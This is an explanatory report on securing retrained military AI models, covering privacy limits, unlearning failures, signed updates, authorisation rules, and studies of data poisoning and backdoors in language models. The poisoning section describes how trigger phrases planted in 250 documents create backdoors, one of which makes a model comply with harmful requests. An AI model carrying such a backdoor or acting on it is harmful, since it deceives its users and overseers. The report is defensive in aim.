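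| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) wrote in Google's announcement that the model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Private training doesn't explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also has a newer design and training method. Still, the large loss on factual questions is to be expected from a method that suppresses rare details. An intelligence model trained this way might write well about air defences in general but fail to recall which battery moved last week.

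### How the loss adds up over updates

Each update that reuses a record reveals a little more about it. By simple addition, 52 weekly updates at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 5.2. Another bound, called advanced composition, grows more slowly in exchange for a small extra failure probability, δ′. For *k* updates, it gives

ε<sub>total</sub> = ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)

With *k* = 52 and δ′ set to one in a million, the two terms are about 3.79 and 0.55, which add up to about 4.3. Both bounds are valid, so the smaller one applies.

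| Updates reusing a record | Simple addition | Advanced composition | Most training records an attack can find at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.11% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.33% |
| 52 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 7.6% |
| 260 (five years) | 26 | 11.2 | No useful limit |

These are upper limits, and a real attack might achieve much less. More exact accounting, like that used for VaultGemma, can also give lower totals. But a guarantee that looks strict for one update can become almost meaningless as updates accumulate over the life of a system.

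If engineers build every release from the clean base model, an enemy needs the whole series to exploit all 52 updates, and one captured release has an ε of only 0.1. If each release builds on the last, the final one alone reflects every update. The brigade could instead use each report in only one update. This would keep the report's ε at 0.1 indefinitely, though the model might gradually forget older reports.

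### Facts repeated in many reports

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single passage. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one passage, the model responds essentially as if it had never been trained on it, but it can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. This is because the limit weakens with each copy. If a fact appears in five passages, the combined ε can reach 5 × 2 = 10, which raises the limit to a factor of e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000.

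Google tested VaultGemma on about a million random samples of its training data and detected no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, then tried about 14,500 passages that each appeared at least five times in a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly for 7.6 per cent of the passages, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained similarly but without the privacy protection. With five attempts per passage, the rates rose to 9.8 and 13.6 per cent. The researchers couldn't inspect VaultGemma's training data, but the result is consistent with its privacy guarantee, which treats each copy of a repeated passage as a separate record.

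If thirty patrol reports place Heron at the pump house, protecting each report separately won't hide the meeting place. The brigade could instead protect all the reports about one source as a single unit, clipping their combined gradient. Sinha and McKenna recommend a similar approach when developers can clearly match data to users. That matching is difficult in intelligence files because a report may describe a source without naming him. Grouping the reports also leaves fewer units to average over, so the noise harms the model more. For facts the model is supposed to learn, such as the shape of a new launcher, hiding every trace of the reports would defeat the purpose of training.

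### Deleting a record after a spill

A spill occurs when classified data reaches a system that isn't cleared for it. Suppose a Top Secret report gets into the training data for a Secret model, and the brigade discovers the mistake a month later. Unlearning methods are meant to change the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on the report. They are much quicker than retraining, but the information often remains in the model.

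Compressing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning had removed. To fit a model onto a drone, engineers may store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.32 becomes 0.3. Unlearning might raise that weight to 0.34, enough to suppress a secret in the uncompressed model, but 0.34 also rounds to 0.3. Rounding weights this way across the whole model can undo much of the deletion. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that compression restored more than 80 per cent of the deleted knowledge in some settings, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier finding of up to 83 per cent.

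*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) compared seven unlearning methods on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Compression to 8 bits did no harm, but compression to 4 bits restored deleted content even in models that had passed an audit at full precision. None of the methods combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports better results for its own method. After 4-bit compression, its score for word-for-word recall of deleted news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8, and the score for books stayed at about 0.9. The brigade would have to audit the compressed file that it installs, since the full-sized model on shore may behave differently.

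A little further training can also restore what unlearning suppressed. Shilov and colleagues used a leading unlearning method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Fifty steps of training on biology articles returned the model to its original level, while a model whose training data had excluded biology and related subjects needed 350. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) turns this comparison into an audit. The auditor trains both the unlearned model and a model that never saw the secret on the same related material, then tests them on details that the material left out. Faster recovery by the unlearned model suggests that it still holds some of the secret. Slow recovery is weaker evidence that the secret is gone, because how the weights are scaled can also affect speed.

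After a spill, unlearning is therefore at best a stopgap for equipment that must stay in service. The brigade should restore a version from before the spill, or retrain from the clean base without the report. Fleshman and colleagues used separate adapters, so they needed to retrain only the affected one, which had less than 0.1 per cent as many weights as the base model. The brigade must also find every copy of the contaminated model, including backups, rejected candidates and any later model trained on its answers, and handle them as Top Secret until it destroys them.

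It can't do that for a drone the enemy captured during the month, and a corrected release would give the enemy a second version to compare with the first. If the report identified Heron, the brigade should assume the enemy can learn his name, and it should move him to safety.

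## Checking and approving updates

After a spill, the brigade has to send out a corrected model, and the equipment that receives it needs a way to reject a fake. Digital signatures are good at stopping forged updates, which come from an unauthorized source, such as an enemy who transmits his own adapter to a drone. They don't stop poisoned updates, in which somebody has put chosen examples into the training data to change what the model learns. A poisoned update still comes from the depot, which signs it without knowing it was poisoned.

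### Signing a release

Suppose the depot is sending version 42 of the mine recogniser to its fleet.

1. The depot's software computes a SHA-384 fingerprint of the model file. It writes the fingerprint into a short release record, along with the file's length, the version number, the type of drone and an expiry date.
2. Signing hardware at the depot signs the record with a post-quantum algorithm from the NSA's list.
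3. The drone's software checks the signature with the depot's public key, which technicians installed earlier.
4. It compares the version number with that of the installed model, and the expiry date with the drone's clock. It refuses the release if the version isn't newer or the date has passed.
5. It computes the fingerprint of the file it received and compares it with the one in the record. Changing a single weight from 0.3100 to 0.3098 would produce a completely different fingerprint.
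6. It stores the new model beside the old one, runs a short self-test and switches over.

The version check is necessary because an old release still has a valid signature. If version 38 failed to detect rubber-coated mines, an enemy who had recorded that release could resend it and bring the weakness back.

The expiry date protects against an enemy who blocks new releases and keeps offering the drone an outdated one. It relies on a correct clock, and a drone that sets its clock by satellite navigation may accept false signals. A record valid for 30 days may expire before a drone that spends 60 days out of contact can install the model, but a record valid for a year gives the enemy a year to misuse it. Expiry should only prevent installation, because if it also shut down the model already on board, an enemy could disable the fleet by jamming its radio link for long enough.

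### Protecting the signing keys

An enemy who steals the signing key can forge releases that pass all these checks. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for software updates, limits the damage by dividing signing among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What its key signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Continued use of a stolen key after its owner replaces it |
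| Targets | The fingerprints of the files | Forged or altered files |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current lists | Mixing parts of different releases, such as an adapter and the wrong base model |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | Passing off an old release as current |

The timestamp key is used for signing often, so it sits on a connected server, where it is more likely to be stolen. A thief who has only that key can't make a drone accept a false model. The root key is rarely used for signing and can stay in a safe.

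TUF also allows an owner to require several signatures for one role. Suppose five officers each hold a key, and an enemy has an independent 5 per cent chance of compromising each one. If three signatures are necessary, the chance that the enemy gets enough keys is

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single key. The three terms are the chances of losing exactly three, four and five keys. The depot can also lose two keys and still issue releases. If any one of the five keys were enough, the risk would instead rise to about 23 per cent.

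But the keys may not be independent. If one percentage point of each key's 5 per cent risk comes from a flaw that all five share, such as a faulty batch of signing devices, the risk with three signatures is about 1.1 per cent, roughly nine times what it would be with independent keys. And if all the officers sign whatever fingerprint the same build server displays, an intruder on that server can get a malicious update approved without stealing any keys.

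Uptane adapts TUF to cars and uses two repositories. One holds the genuine files, and its most important signing keys stay offline. The other, called the director, is online and chooses which files each vehicle should install. A car's main computer accepts a file only if both repositories have signed metadata for it, but components with the least computing power may check only the director's signature. An intruder who takes over the director can therefore get the main computer to accept a genuine file meant for another vehicle, but not a forged one. In a navy, such an attack could leave a drone in the Persian Gulf running the model meant for the Baltic.

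The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a model-signing standard in 2025. An AI model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and the table that splits text into tokens. Software that follows the standard computes a fingerprint of every file and signs a manifest listing them all. The signature shows who signed the model and whether anyone has changed it since, even if only the token table was swapped. A drone still needs TUF or something similar to reject old versions.

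All these designs protect a file after somebody has decided to sign it. A SHA-384 fingerprint does not show how the model will behave, so three honest officers with uncompromised keys could all validly sign a recogniser that had learned to ignore one kind of mine.

### How much poison an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents in a model's training data matters much more than their share. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned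 document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the documents' smaller share of the training data.

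Armed forces are more likely to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a backdoor into Llama 3.1 8B, so that it refused harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the backdoor worked. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally, even when a similar phrase appeared in its place. Its scores on standard tests were close to those of a model fine-tuned on clean data.

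A brigade therefore can't count on older, trusted reports to dilute a poisoned batch. If every release trains on the whole archive, a double agent who supplies three false reports a week would contribute 250 in about 19 months. If each release instead continues from the previous one and trains only on new reports, clean data may gradually erode the backdoor. The researchers found that at least 1,700 further steps of clean training weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, though how much depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

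The figure of 250 isn't a safe limit, because other attacks have needed fewer documents. The researchers cite one in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to give arbitrary phrases a negative meaning. A more complicated behaviour than writing gibberish, such as leaking files only during a particular operation, may need more than 250. The researchers didn't test whether their backdoors from initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They also worked only with language models, so their result doesn't show how many decoys an enemy would have to lay to mislead a mine recogniser.

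### Poisoning that makes a model leak

An enemy can also poison a model to find out what else is in its training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who adds records to the training data once and afterwards can only query the finished model. The attacker has to make the model's answer depend on whether the suspected record was already in the data. Planting many copies of that record doesn't help, because the model then becomes confident about it either way.

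The method is easiest to follow for a simple recogniser that labels a picture by a majority vote of the three most similar pictures in its training data. Suppose an enemy wants to know whether a navy has a certain photograph of a mine. The enemy plants two copies of it, one labelled "mine" and one labelled "rock", and a slightly altered version labelled "rock".

- If the navy has the photograph, the three closest matches are its own copy and the two planted copies, and "mine" wins by two votes to one.
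- If it doesn't, the altered version takes third place, and "rock" wins by two votes to one.

One query then gives the answer with certainty. Neural networks don't allow that certainty, but poisoning still made the attack much more effective. Planting eight images in the CIFAR-10 training set, about 0.02 per cent of the data, raised the attack's true-positive rate for a chosen image from 7 to 59 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The researchers also hid a six-digit number in Wikipedia text and trained a language model on it. Planting 64 sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to find the number from 9,018 to 230.

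Poisoning had the largest effect on records that were otherwise hardest to detect. This weakens a reassuring finding about extraction, that a secret appearing only once in an archive seldom leaks. An enemy who knows enough about a report to target it may be able to remove that protection.

In a 2024 paper that Wang and Luan cite, Wen and colleagues tampered with a pretrained model rather than with the victim's data. When the victim fine-tuned that model, the fine-tuning data leaked more than it would have from a clean model. An agency that downloads an open model and trains it on secret reports is exposed to this attack. Checking the publisher's signature would not reveal the tampering if it happened before the publisher signed the model.

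Encryption between partners doesn't solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker who supplied half of the training data could reduce the error rate of membership inference on everyone else's records by a factor of eight. An ally, or a captured drone in a federated fleet, could follow a secure training protocol exactly and still contribute harmful data.

Differential privacy still protects individual records in a poisoned dataset, because its guarantee applies to any dataset, but it does little to prevent a backdoor. With ε = 2 per record, the limit on the combined effect of 250 records is a factor of e<sup>500</sup>, which is no limit in practice.

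### Checks on a poisoned update

Because signatures can't detect poison, the depot has to examine the data and the finished model before release and watch the model afterwards.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Data from unknown sources, or data that someone altered after collection | False content from a genuine source |
| Filtering the training data | Gibberish, duplicates and conflicting labels | Poison that resembles ordinary reports |
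| Tests on held-out missions | Loss of accuracy on known tasks | Behaviour that depends on a secret trigger |
| Leakage tests | Secrets that the model readily repeats | A record that the enemy has targeted, or a better attack |
| Staged release | Faults that appear often in service | Faults that are rare, or that the enemy can hold back |
| Rollback | Continued use of a model known to be bad | Secrets that have already leaked, and poison still in the archive |

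Provenance is a record of where each item of data came from and what has happened to it since. In their May 2025 guidance on AI data security, the NSA and partner agencies call for organisations to track provenance, verify fingerprints in storage and transit, sign trusted revisions, and look for anomalies before training. Provenance can show that a sonar image came from drone 17 and that nobody has altered it, but not that the object in the image was a decoy. It is most useful after the brigade discovers a problem. If the brigade exposes a double agent, for example, it can use the record to find every report he supplied and every release trained on those reports.

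If the count of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as the poisoning experiments suggest, the brigade could also use provenance to cap the number of training records from any one source. With a cap of 25, an enemy would have to corrupt ten sources to plant 250 documents. The brigade would lose some good reports from its most productive informants, and an attack that needs fewer documents might still succeed.

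Filters would probably catch the crudest attacks. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents containing gibberish that is easy to detect, and Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide their planted records. Both experiments therefore measure the effect of poison already in the training data, but not how much of it would get past a careful filter.

For held-out tests, a navy should set aside entire missions instead of randomly chosen recordings. Two images of the same seabed taken seconds apart are almost identical, so a model trained on one has practically seen the other. The number of tests also limits what they can show. If a recogniser finds all the mines in 300 independent test recordings, its operators can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of mines like those. This result doesn't rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger. If a trigger occurs naturally in one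 recording in a million, a set of 10,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of containing it. Testers who guess at triggers may also miss it, since the fine-tuned model behaved normally when given a phrase similar to its trigger.

For leakage tests, the brigade can plant invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data and then measure how easily an attacker could recover them. A common measure is exposure:

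exposure = log<sub>2</sub>(possible values) − log<sub>2</sub>(guesses needed)

A six-digit number has a million possible values, so the maximum exposure is 19.9 bits. In the *Truth Serum* experiment, poisoning raised the exposure of the hidden number from about 6.8 to 12.1 bits. The brigade could block any release in which a canary's exposure exceeded an agreed limit. Canaries measure how much the model memorises in general, but they wouldn't reveal that an enemy had targeted the report about Heron with poisoned data. Image recognisers need a separate inversion test.

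In a staged release, the navy might install version 42 on three of its 30 drones and let each complete ten missions. Those 30 missions would have a 79 per cent chance of revealing a fault that shows up in one mission in 20, but only a 3 per cent chance of revealing one that shows up in one mission in 1,000. An enemy who controls the trigger can wait until the whole fleet has the new model.

Rollback conflicts with the rule that a drone must refuse old versions. The depot can resolve this by giving the old model a new number. If version 42 turns out to be bad, the depot signs the contents of version 41 again and releases them as version 43. The engineers must also find out when the poisoned data entered the archive, because version 41 may have been trained on it too. They must remove that data before they train again. The depot can't replace the model on a drone that is out of contact until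 the drone reconnects.

### When a change needs a new authorisation

Even a release that passes every test carries some risk, and somebody has to accept it. In the US forces, a system generally needs an authority to operate (ATO), a senior official's decision that the risk of running it is acceptable. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets out the basic rules. An ordinary authorisation lasts up to three years, but a significant change to the system can require a new decision sooner.

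NIST's guide to this process lists examples of significant changes, such as a new operating system or application, or a change to the encryption or the types of information the system handles. Retraining a model isn't among them, so the authorising official has to decide whether it is significant. Judging by the examples, monthly retraining of a mine recogniser on more sonar recordings looks routine. Adding informants' reports to a language model's training data looks significant, because the weights may then contain a new kind of secret. Changing to another supplier's base model is probably significant too.

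The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) recognises that AI systems may change continually in operation, for instance through periodic or continuous updates to their training data. It recommends that system owners examine the outputs, at least at every re-authorisation, to determine whether the system now handles different types of data or belongs in a different security category. If a system is updated monthly and re-authorised every three years, 36 versions could go into service between these reviews. Organisations are also supposed to apply the guide in their annual reviews of security controls, which would reduce the number to 12.

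The guide is mostly advice. Each part of the department can choose the measures that suit its systems, but it can't skip steps in the authorisation process or accept unmanageable risks.

### Continuous authorisation

A working group quoted in FedTech (2025) estimates that a first authorisation under the ordinary process takes between six months and three years, and that the delay sometimes adds more than $1.5 million to a system's operating costs. If every release took that long to approve, the Navy would gain very little from retraining its mine recognisers in six days.

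Under continuous authorisation, an official authorises a team and its production process, and the team can then release new versions without further approval as long as it stays within agreed limits. The Pentagon requires constant monitoring of security controls, active defence against attacks and a secure software supply chain. It published a guide to the method in April 2024, when many defence agencies described authorisation as the longest step in deploying software, according to the news site MeriTalk. The Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* sets out related rules for software programmes, which must build in automated security testing and may release security fixes outside the normal schedule.

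In September 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase approach to cyber risk that also relies on continuous monitoring. The Army has since automated part of the approval process for outside suppliers, and companies can now submit code to an Army platform and have it tested almost immediately (Mitchell, 2026). Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants a company to be able to log in and get a "green check mark" within minutes. The Army also plans to add leading AI models to the platform to strengthen its security tools. David Wright, an Army software architect, said the aim was to make the process more accessible without lowering the requirements.

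Continuous authorisation works better for code than for weights. A scanner can search code for known flaws, but there is no comparable list of dangerous patterns in weights. A model that had learned a backdoor from 250 documents could pass because its code was flawless. To extend continuous authorisation to retrained models, the automated process would have to include the data filters, held-out missions and leakage tests, and stop any release that scored below set thresholds. Somebody independent of the training team would need to control the test data.

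The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, covers software that developers write with the help of AI. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. A human must also approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical for security or safety. The same record would be useful for a retrained model, but human approval would be a weaker check, because a reviewer can read a changed line of code but can't tell what 131,072 new numbers in an adapter will do.

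### What Congress requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, the annual law that sets US defence policy, came into force on 18 December 2025 with several provisions on AI security. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Department of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address threats including model tampering, data leakage, model extraction and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing and monitoring. A review of current practice was due by 31 August.

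US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors that addresses data poisoning, tampering and theft, and the Department of Defense must write it into its procurement rules. The framework applies to training data, model weights and evaluation software as well as finished systems, so it could affect every stage of a contractor's update process. For the models that attackers want most, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

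A third provision, section 1533, deals with assessment. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), it required a new team by June 2026 and a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The defence association AFCEA points out that the same act also requires an "expedited review process" for products seeking an authority to operate.

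Public documents don't show how far the department has got in carrying out sections 1512 and 1513. The reports these sections require go to committees of Congress, which needn't publish them. As of December 2026, the deadline for the assessment framework is six months away, so forces are approving retrained models without the common standards it should contain.

### The demand for speed

The department's leaders have meanwhile pushed for faster deployment. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the newest commercial models to be available to the department within 30 days of their public release. He created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. In a June memo, President Trump also pressed national-security agencies to move faster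 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*).

Hegseth also defined responsible AI as including capabilities "employed securely". The legal publication Lawfare sees cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree, but suspects that the department's assessment framework may focus less on safety than the law's wording suggests.

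The 30-day target has been hard to meet. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than six months after OpenAI announced it for the platform. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes months of that time to security testing. ChatGPT was a new product on unclassified networks, and later versions may be approved faster.

Congress may write the target into law. In May, a subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed a process for deploying AI systems within 30 days of public release, partly by reusing evidence from earlier authorisations. The draft also proposed a register of each system's versions and security status. For systems that influence the use of force, it called for procedures to field them quickly after "material changes" to software, models or data. These procedures would help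 settle when a retrained model needs new approval, but the draft left the department to write them. An October bill would instead add reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### How long a check is worth waiting for

Fast updates matter most when the current model has a known weakness, because ships remain exposed to it during the review. C4ISRNET's *How achievable is the continuous authority to operate model* (2024), an opinion article, warns that delays in authorisation can have significant consequences on the battlefield. Long reviews may also make releases larger and less frequent, so testers have more changes to examine at once.

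The main argument for slow updates is that a later correction can't undo some kinds of harm. If an enemy has already copied an adapter, for example, correcting it won't make the secrets in it safe again. Waiting also allows better evidence to emerge. A brigade that waits two months before training on a new informant's reports may discover first that he was lying.

The two sides differ over how often releases are poisoned, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each day of delay causes the fleet to miss one mine, while a poisoned release would cause it to miss 100. If one release in 200 is poisoned, skipping the check would cause the fleet to miss an extra half a mine on average, so even a perfect check justifies only half a day's delay. If one in ten is poisoned, a perfect check justifies ten days' delay. Nobody has good figures for how often enemies poison military training data. The rate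 also depends on the checks, since an enemy who learns that releases go out unexamined has more reason to try.

Forces can approve some changes faster than others. US medical regulators let makers of AI devices specify future changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. An authorising official could approve a similar plan for the mine recogniser. A model retrained on the usual kinds of sonar data could be released within days if it passed automated tests. A new data source, base model or level of classification would need a full review. In an emergency, a commander could send a less tested model to a few drones while the others kept the old one. An enemy would probably target the fast route, so the depot should sometimes pick routine releases at random for a full review.

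This scheme works poorly for a model that learns on board, because its weights change after installation. Their fingerprint then no longer matches the signed one, and no official sees the new version before the drone uses it. The official can approve only the learning method and its limits, such as how far the weights may move from the signed version. The drone could also reload the signed model at the start of each mission, which would remove anything the enemy had taught the model, along with everything useful it had learned.
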